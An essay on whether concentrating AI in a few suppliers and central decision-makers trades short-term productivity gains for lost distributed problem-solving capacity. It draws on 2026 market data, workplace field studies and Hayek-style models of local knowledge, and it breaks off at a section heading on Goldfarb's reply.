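# Centralised AI and distributed problem-solving: short-term gains, long-term losses, and whether concentration is acceptable

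## What is being centralised and what may be lost

The centralisation of artificial intelligence is the tendency of AI capability, and of the decisions people base on it, to gather in a small number of companies, systems or offices. A handful of firms build the most capable AI models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these models many questions that they once worked out for themselves or took to a colleague, a trade forum or a library. Few dispute that this saves time, but there is disagreement about what the older habits supported, such as the practice of working things out and the places where people compared notes. If those decline slowly while output rises at once, a society could make a trade that it later regrets and struggles to undo. The word "centralised" covers several different things, and without separating them it is hard to discuss whether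 the danger is real and whether having few AI suppliers causes it.

### Three meanings of "centralised"

Provider concentration means a small number of companies supply the AI models that most people and firms use. Centralised decision-making means one office or system makes choices that many people once made on the spot. Homogeneity means different users get the same or similar answers, whether or not they use the same provider.

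Suppose ten hospitals all buy AI to help read chest scans from one vendor. Provider concentration is then very high, but a radiologist at each hospital may still weigh the model's suggestion against what she knows of the patient and overrule it, so the ten staffs still decide separately. Now suppose the hospitals buy from ten different vendors, all of which trained their models on much the same public scans, in which a certain rare tumour hardly appears. No supplier dominates, but all ten models miss that tumour, so a second opinion from another hospital's model would repeat the mistake. Decision-making can also be centralised when the AI market is open, for example if a health authority has one office decide which patients at all ten hospitals get a follow-up scan. That office might consult several vendors' models or none at all.

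The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A hospital that fears an outage or a price rise at its only vendor needs a second supplier. A second supplier won't help with the missed tumour if its model has the same gap; that requires a model trained on different data, or a radiologist who reads some scans unaided. Neither remedy helps a ward whose staff may not depart from the central office's instructions. The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the people on the spot hold the knowledge of particular circumstances applies there. Finally, a radiologist who relies on the model every day may get worse at reading scans, even if the hospital built the model itself and leaves every decision to her. Breaking up the vendor would not prevent this loss, because it comes from using AI at all.

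### What distributed capacity consists of

Centralised AI puts distributed problem-solving capacity at risk. This is the ability of many separate people and organisations to find, test and share solutions. It consists of their knowledge, skills and channels for sharing, and the variety of their approaches.

An ordinary example shows all of these. A pump at a small-town waterworks shuts down on certain cold nights, and the manual doesn't explain why. An engineer spends two days tracing the fault to a sensor whose voltage drops in the cold, which makes the controller register a dry pipe. She fits a small heater and posts the cause and the fix on a forum for people who maintain such pumps. Months later, an engineer at a brewery in another country finds her post. He has the same controller but no room for a heater, so he changes a threshold in the software and adds that to the thread.

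Knowledge here is how pumps and controllers work and, now, what this fault is. Skill is what let the first engineer trace a fault that nobody had described, and a person can know a great deal about pumps without having it. The forum is a channel for sharing, as are trade journals, apprenticeships and phone calls to former colleagues. The heater and the changed threshold are the variety, because two people in different circumstances tried different things and the trade now has a second fix if one turns out to fail. Each of these can decline without the others. If the forum closes, both engineers are as capable as before, but the brewery has to spend two days of its own on the fault.

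If the waterworks engineer instead describes the symptoms to an AI system and gets the right answer in a minute, her employer saves two days. But she gets no practice at tracing the fault, and she writes nothing up.

In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it has no incentive to consider. Her forum post had one, because it saved the brewery two days and she gained nothing from that. A person in her position can sensibly take the quick answer, but the trade can still end up with less shared learning than its members would want.

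The other term is steady state, a level that, once reached, stays the same from one period to the next. In an invented example, 5 per cent of a trade's experienced engineers retire each year and 50 beginners a year become experienced. The trade settles at 1,000 experienced engineers, since 5 per cent of 1,000 is 50. If AI takes over the jobs on which beginners used to learn, so that only 30 a year become experienced, the number falls slowly towards 600. After ten years the trade still has about 840, and the shortage may look small, whereas the savings from AI appeared in the first year. Recovery is also slow, and a trade that has fallen to 600 and goes back to training 50 a year has only about 760 a decade later.

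### The argument against concentration

The case against concentration rests on four premises:

1. Relying on a few AI systems raises output now.
2. That reliance shrinks distributed problem-solving capacity.
3. AI will not replace what the capacity does.
4. The loss outweighs the gain and is costly to reverse.

The critic concedes that centralised AI raises output now. If it did not, the critic's case would be easier, because there would be no gain to weigh against the loss. A defender of concentration therefore has little reason to deny the gain and more reason to dispute that it is short-term. If models keep improving, the gain may grow every year, so calling it short-term assumes what the critic needs to show.

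A defender of centralised AI can reply that people's capacity may not shrink, because they do something with the time they save. The waterworks engineer may spend her two days on a harder fault, or a technician who could never have traced the sensor problem may learn how from the AI's explanation. A defender can also accept that capacity shrinks but deny that concentration is the cause. If engineers lose practice because they use AI, they would lose it just as fast with fifty suppliers as with three. Critics usually do not distinguish "a few systems" from "AI" here, but their case against concentration depends on which of them causes the loss.

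A defender of centralised AI can accept that people's capacity to solve problems will shrink and still argue that AI will do the work instead. A model that diagnoses the sensor fault could give the fix to every user on the same day, which no forum manages. To answer this, a critic has to identify some part of the work that AI will go on doing badly, perhaps noticing that a problem exists or knowing things that nobody has written down. This part of the argument depends more than any other on forecasts about AI, which are the hardest claims in it to check.

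The last premise claims that the losses are both large and hard to reverse, and defenders of concentration can dispute either claim. How large the losses seem depends partly on how much weight a person gives to losses that arrive decades from now. If a society could repair a large loss in a year, that loss would perhaps only be a reason to watch closely. On this point, defenders note that people can retrain and that firms can switch to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without asking the maker each time.

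### Who supplies AI in late 2026

AI is more concentrated in some layers of the industry than in others. Very few firms make the most capable models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top publicly available model on the Progress Index, a scale from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put the company's spending on infrastructure and compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter's review of the second quarter, counted five companies able to fund a cutting-edge model and judged that the spending had not brought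 three of them success. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the lead. By August the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), thought those two faced wider competition for customers, because open-weight models could now do many of the same coding jobs.

Ownership of the chips is also concentrated, though partly among different owners. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Computing power is also concentrated by country. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the global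 total.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from the companies just named. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain (Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 to 2.5 million) and leave out Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside these five labs. Google and Meta run their advertising and recommendation systems on it, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and the big clouds all offer competing companies' models, including open-weight ones. Owning 71 per cent of the chips is therefore far from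 supplying 71 per cent of the answers people get, though it does give the owners power over price and access.

Open-weight models are the main check on the leading developers, and they trail closed models by months. Raschka measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

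Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months for the same kind of skill. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Public scores may therefore overstate the ability of open models, since their makers can tune them to questions they have seen.

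Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for it needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scores about ten points lower than the top one, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. Most users of the strongest open models will have to rent them from somebody with a data centre, so it still matters who owns the chips.

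Developers use open models heavily, but closed models lead in revenue and production use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten busiest in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those, Tom's Hardware reported from Mozilla's figures. Yet closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are almost a year apart, but cheap open models with heavy traffic and little income would explain both. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reported Mozilla's survey of developers, in which 79 per cent used open models but only 51 per cent had put one into production, against 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, which makes its finding that they lag in production somewhat more credible. These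 figures don't cover ordinary users, who mostly stick to one app. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI.

For those users the newest development is the personal agent, an AI system that sends email, books tables and buys things on a person's behalf. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun points out that the big platforms tie such agents to products people already have: Meta's Muse comes with Instagram and WhatsApp, Microsoft's Copilot with Office, and Google's Gemini with Android phones and the company's search engine. He argues that an agent with data on its owner's habits and access to her calendar and bank account is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Von Thun writes as an advocate, since he directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, but he concedes that the market for agents is still competitive.

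In a speech at Yale University on 12 November 2026, which the press reported as a warning about AI concentration, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that if a small number of AI firms dominate and take most of the returns, their owners' wealth will surge, and smaller businesses may fall behind large ones that can afford the best systems (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026; The Tribune, *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*). He thought the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented" (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). But he also said that vigorous competition had so far kept access to AI "fairly broad", and that smaller firms could meet many of their needs with less advanced models.

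Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, is less sure that competition will last. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he fears that a crash like the one that hit the railroads would let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Barr's speech at Yale was about who gets the money. Citing it as evidence that society is losing the ability to solve problems is a stretch, though a firm that loses market share may well lose skilled staff too. Four days later, in Milan, he discussed something closer to homogeneity. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), as reported in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he raised the possibility that growing reliance on AI models in trading could produce herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets. This could happen even without a dominant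 supplier, because traders using models from a dozen competing firms could all sell at the same time if those models had learned to react alike.

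## What relying on a few large AI systems gains

The gain in output that critics of concentration concede combines what people gain from using AI at all with what they gain from having a few large firms supply it. Economists have measured the gain from using AI many times. A defence of concentration has to show a gain from having few suppliers, and the evidence for that is mostly theory about costs.

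### Why supply tends towards a few firms

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain the tendency towards a few large AI systems mainly by their cost structure. A developer pays the same to train a model whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular trade costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows, which economists call economies of scale. One model can also edit letters, check code and plan holidays, so the training cost is spread across many markets.

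If a firm spends F on training a model and c per user on running it, its average cost per user is F/N + c, where N is its number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people want an AI system and that running it costs $20 per user per year. Each firm trains its own new model every year, and the firms split the users evenly.

| Number of firms | Cost per user if training costs $1 billion | Cost per user if training costs $10 billion |
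|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $1,020 |
| 10 | $30 | $120 |
| 3 | $23 | $50 |
| 1 | $21 | $30 |

If training costs $1 billion, merging ten firms into one saves $9 per user, but merging three into one saves only $2, so most of the saving comes well before monopoly. If training costs $10 billion, ten firms would each need $120 per user to cover their costs, while a single firm would need $30, and some of the ten would drop out. Users benefit only if the price falls with the cost, and a single supplier with a cost of $30 per user might still charge $100.

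Korinek and Vipra expected training costs to keep rising, because the leading developers had been using about four times as much computing power each year as the year before. Higher costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. But the market was growing too, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

Anthropic's filing to go public shows that it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.3 times as high. Economies of scale probably don't explain all of that gap, since the company also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted its models.

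Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, and that it must pay for some of this even if it doesn't use it. To recoup the money, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Few companies can make commitments this large, and those that do need a great many customers to pay for them.

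Newcomers need more than money to enter the market, because chips and skilled people are scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. They also say that engineers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new firm has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) recounts how Moonshot ran into the chip problem in July 2026. Its Kimi K3 model ranked third on a leading index at release, but soon afterwards Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve the demand.

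A large firm may also learn more, because its users' questions and corrections help it improve the next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates such a market and finds a threshold beyond which it tips from several competitors to one. It is unclear whether the real industry is near that threshold. Korinek and Vipra think user data is a minor source of improvement, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the last.

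They worry more about a laboratory using its best model to build the next one, because a small lead could then grow on its own. Anthropic is openly trying to do this. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

### What keeps prices down

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent. Prices then barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

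That no longer describes the top of the market. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A firm that charged only its running costs could never pay for training, so this margin is not necessarily a sign of market power. Even with it, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

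The market has become less concentrated since 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated", which fits the older American cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration, but the guidelines US competition authorities issued in 2023 lowered that cut-off to 1,800. A high score needn't mean weak competition, because efficient firms may simply have won customers, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes from the work of the economist Carl Shapiro.

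Prices fell steeply over the same years. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from the OpenRouter marketplace and Microsoft's cloud service and found that models that were state of the art in 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper. The average price customers paid per token, the small chunk of text that providers charge for, hardly changed because buyers kept moving up to better models. Cheaper computing and better software would have lowered prices even without rivals, so competition doesn't explain the whole fall.

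Open-weight models add competitive pressure that a closed rival can't, because any company with the hardware can sell access to them. More than 20 companies hosted some of these models in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found them about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of similar ability. Even so, they had less than 30 per cent of the traffic that year. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23 per cent by July 2026. Their own traffic still grew almost fortyfold over that period. Open models can also restrain prices without winning any customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the option of switching to them limits what closed providers can charge.

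Some customers can use that option more easily than others. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long contract and can cut their spending at any time. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others still sent over 90 per cent of their work to one.

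*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10 per cent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Price mattered much more when customers chose between companies hosting the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent price cut by a host brought slightly more than 10 per cent extra use. Changing hosts is easy, but changing models means rebuilding tools and testing everything again. Banks and hospitals also want a supplier they can hold to a contract. Competition is therefore strongest for routine work and weaker where mistakes are serious.

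### What field studies found

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents at an American software firm that introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, and suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Among less skilled and less experienced agents the gain was 30 per cent, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the rest.

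A randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba found much smaller effects. In early 2024 the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recent recruits an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer chat. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers four weeks and 2.56 million chats. Access cut the time to identify a problem by 8.2 per cent (about three seconds) and the whole chat by 1.1 per cent (about six seconds out of nearly eight minutes). Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often.

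Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so using the assistant had a larger effect than just having access to it. The top fifth of agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. They used it less than their colleagues did, so blind trust in the AI probably wasn't the cause. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how these agents handled several customers at once.

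Results for programmers have varied most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which summarises the earlier experiments, reports that developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8 per cent faster. In three field experiments at large firms, developers completed more tasks with an AI assistant, and the less experienced gained most. But in early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their own tasks, and those tasks took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026).

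That slowdown didn't last. METR ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6 per cent overall and about 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR calls its data very weak evidence on the size of the gain, and the models on sale now are considerably better than the ones it tested.

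Novices gained most in customer support and in the company coding trials, where AI could give them what good workers already knew. Their advantage disappears where AI gets the answer wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes an experiment in which the weakest management consultants gained most on ordinary tasks, but performance dropped by about 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's ability, because the consultants believed its confident mistakes. The best predictor of who gains may be skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers, rather than experience or education. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. This skill predicted who benefited, whereas previous grades and knowledge didn't. People without it gained little or even lost.

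### Why the national figures look smaller

National productivity has not jumped, as it might if workers gained 15 per cent. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of its growth range over the past two years. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms used AI but reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, although executives expected large effects to come. In line with that hope, firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), which expected the figure to reach $2,068 in 2026.

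Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between the time AI saves on individual tasks and its effect on national productivity. Suppose AI can help with a fifth of a firm's working hours, staff use it for half of those, and it cuts the time they take by 15 per cent. The firm saves 1.5 per cent of its hours. Spread over three years, that is half a per cent a year, which is hard to see in national productivity figures because they vary by more than that for other reasons.

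Bottlenecks reduce the gain further. Alibaba's agents took about 36 seconds to identify the customer's problem in a chat that lasted 466 seconds, and they spent much of the rest waiting for sellers or internal systems to approve a solution. An assistant that diagnosed every problem instantly would still shorten the chat by less than 8 per cent. National statistics also do not capture some of what AI improves, such as how satisfied a customer is with the same refund.

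Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new tool, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, so the figures could still improve. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the firm-level research, warns that some datasets record who invents AI while others record who uses it, and that the choice of dataset can change the conclusion.

### How much of the gain needs few suppliers

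All these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. None compares a market of three suppliers with a market of thirty, so they can't show that concentration helps. Alibaba used its own models. The American software firm used GPT-3, and many suppliers could now provide something better, since 16 laboratories had surpassed GPT-4 by the end of 2024. The 15 per cent gain would very likely remain if any AI company were broken up. Any coordination gains from having one decision-maker don't depend on the number of AI suppliers either.

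The better argument for concentration is that it may produce better models. Suppose customers contribute $10 billion a year towards training. Ten firms could each spend $1 billion on much the same model, or one firm could spend it all on a far bigger one. Bigger training runs have generally produced better models, so splitting the market may leave users with less capable ones, perhaps most of all in work such as OpenAI's recent proofs in mathematics. Korinek and Vipra mention another possible saving, since a company that makes both chips and models avoids adding one profit margin on top of another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which charts links among about 9,700 organisations, argues that specialisation makes the industry more efficient. It doesn't estimate by how much, and an industry can specialise without having only two or three firms in each speciality.

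*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* comes closest to measuring the saving. Among the models it covers, those that cost 10 per cent more to train were priced only about 4 per cent higher, which the paper attributes to providers spreading the training cost over more users. This supports the cost theory, but it doesn't show that users would pay less if there were fewer firms. Over the past three years, prices fell sharply while the market became less concentrated.

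Kimi K3 is a problem for the argument from quality because it suggests that building frontier models may not require a very large company. Its developer, Moonshot, had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, far less than Anthropic's, yet the model came close to the leaders. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, against $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although Kimi was less than half as fast.

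It may have got there partly by copying them, however. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. If cheap rivals depend on copying, somebody else has to pay to develop the original models, and breaking up the leaders would slow everyone down.

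Taboga doubts that copying goes that far, though he considers the question open. An imitating model is trained only on the situations its teacher got into, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of straying from the teacher's path at each step, its chance of straying at least once in a 100-step task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Many users would hardly notice the loss of the very best models. Demirer and colleagues found that nine-tenths of the traffic they studied went to models well below the most capable available, and that translation and role-play used much weaker ones. Programmers did buy models close to the best, so any gain from having few suppliers is probably in difficult work like programming.

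## Local knowledge and who should make decisions

The number of AI suppliers doesn't determine whether people on the spot or a central office should act on what the models produce. Economists who discuss that choice often start from a 1945 essay about socialist planning.

### Hayek's answer to the planners

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody could gather in one place all the facts needed to use an economy's resources well. He was answering socialist economists, mainly Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. Ludwig von Mises had claimed in 1920 that a state owning every factory couldn't plan sensibly, because without markets for machines and materials it would have no prices to show which were scarce. Lange replied that a planning board could find those prices by trial and error, as Fernández Salguero recounts in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*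 (2026). The board would announce prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust, and factories would respond much as they would to market prices.

Hayek accepted that a single mind holding all the data could work out the best plan, and that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But he thought those experts would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman may know that a machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics omit them because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. A decision may depend on those differences, so Hayek wanted to leave it to the "man on the spot".

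That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of that information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek was defending competition, which he described as planning by many separate people. He placed monopoly halfway between competition and central planning, so his argument has some bearing on very large companies as well as governments.

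Some local knowledge is easy to put into words but soon out of date, like news of the half-empty steamer. Some is tacit, meaning that it is hard to put into words or data. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower's story. She picks this up from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but she couldn't list these cues if asked. A booking system can send news of the steamer to head office in seconds, but the manager's hunch is much harder to send.

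### Headquarters and local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how far powerful AI weakens Hayek's case. They consider AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which is well beyond the systems in the field studies. Their principle, as they put it at a workshop, is to "co-locate knowledge and decision-making". Hayek argued for doing this by leaving decisions to the people who have the knowledge. If AI can bring that knowledge to the centre, decisions could be made there instead.

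Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Contracts are incomplete, meaning nobody can write down in advance everything that will matter. For example, headquarters can't pay a manager by the hour for learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, because it can't check how much she has learned. She makes the effort only if she expects a good share of the extra profit. Her share depends on what she could earn if she and headquarters stopped working together, which in turn depends on who owns the café. The best arrangement gives ownership, and the decision rights that come with it, to whoever will make the most valuable effort as a result.

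The model divides profit according to the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over the six orders in which the three parties could join. In the model, an hour of a manager's effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café, L when headquarters controls both cafés and can run them together, and a when she runs her own café without headquarters. L is the coordination multiplier, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures local autonomy.

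| Who has joined before her | Share of the six orders | Worth of her effort if headquarters owns both cafés | Worth of her effort if she owns hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and the other manager | 1/3 | same | same |
| Headquarters only | 1/6 | L | 1 |
| Nobody, or only the other manager | 1/2 | 0 | a |

The first row cancels out. Central ownership gives her an incentive of L/6, and local ownership gives her 1/6 + a/2, so she works harder under central ownership if L is greater than 1 + 3a. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above that threshold everybody invests more and central ownership is better. If a is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, and running the cafés together has to make her effort 60 per cent more valuable. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

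The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose L is 1.3 and a is still 0.2. The manager has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood under central ownership (1.3 against 1.6), while headquarters has more reason to invest. Central ownership can still be better for the firm if headquarters' effort matters enough. Cases like this should worry a critic of centralisation most, because the firm gains while its managers learn less. The model also leaves out whatever people outside the firm would have learned from those managers.

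The second result is Hayek's argument in this framework. Suppose a café is useless without what its manager knows, and she can't pass that knowledge on. When headquarters is dealing with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because its manager isn't there to run it. L drops out of the second row of the table, and headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but the managers still lose their fallback if they don't own them. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination might have been. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the first result applies again, and central ownership is better if L is large enough.

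The third result deals with the limits of attention. Headquarters has N sites but can process the information from only K of them in time to act on it. If the sites are alike, central ownership is certain to win when

L > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten sites and a at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. L must then exceed about 2.49 if headquarters can process five sites, and about 1.24 if it can process all ten. If coordination makes effort 50 per cent more valuable (L = 1.5), headquarters must be able to process at least nine sites to meet the condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since by 2025 a model could already take in hundreds of pages or more at once and look up the rest.

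This result probably makes a weak headquarters look worse than it is. The model compares only two arrangements, one where the centre owns everything it can and one where the managers do. A chain that could process information from only five cafés might run those five and leave the others to their managers. The model is also about centralised decision-making and includes no AI suppliers, so breaking up the largest AI companies would change none of its three conditions.

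### Can the knowledge be moved?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes local knowledge transferable partly by learning from records of what skilled people do. One of their examples is the customer support assistant in *Generative AI at Work*, which seems to have spread the best agents' habits to beginners. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can also work out the tacit knowledge behind experts' decisions and write it down as steps for novices.

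Other researchers doubt that this captures all knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a dispute in which Budding argues that language models can acquire one kind of tacit knowledge, while Collins and Thorne reply that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups. Scientists learn which papers to take seriously by talking within small circles of specialists, and models currently have no access to those conversations. The Cosmos Institute adds that somebody has to decide what to record, so a bank's data might include the transcript of a meeting but not the handshake. It admits that driving was once a standard example of tacit skill and that cars now drive themselves, but thinks that reading people's intentions is a different problem. I'm not confident that this distinction will last, given how quickly similar ones have changed, but a model can't learn from what nobody recorded.

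Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several limits to centralising decisions with AI. Models do worse on rare cases, such as unusual diagnoses, because they have few examples to learn from. A signal takes at least several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

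### The evidence from retail

Their evidence that decisions are already moving to the centre comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s, store managers at the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies got instructions from a program at headquarters on when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's restocking orders. Central managers chose what each store would sell. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

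The two company histories are good evidence that information technology can take decisions away from managers. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a chain can grow while its managers keep their freedom, and chains have grown for reasons other than software. Most of these changes also came before generative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They mention an Anthropic experiment in which a model ran a small shop and failed to make a profit.

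### Goldfarb's reply

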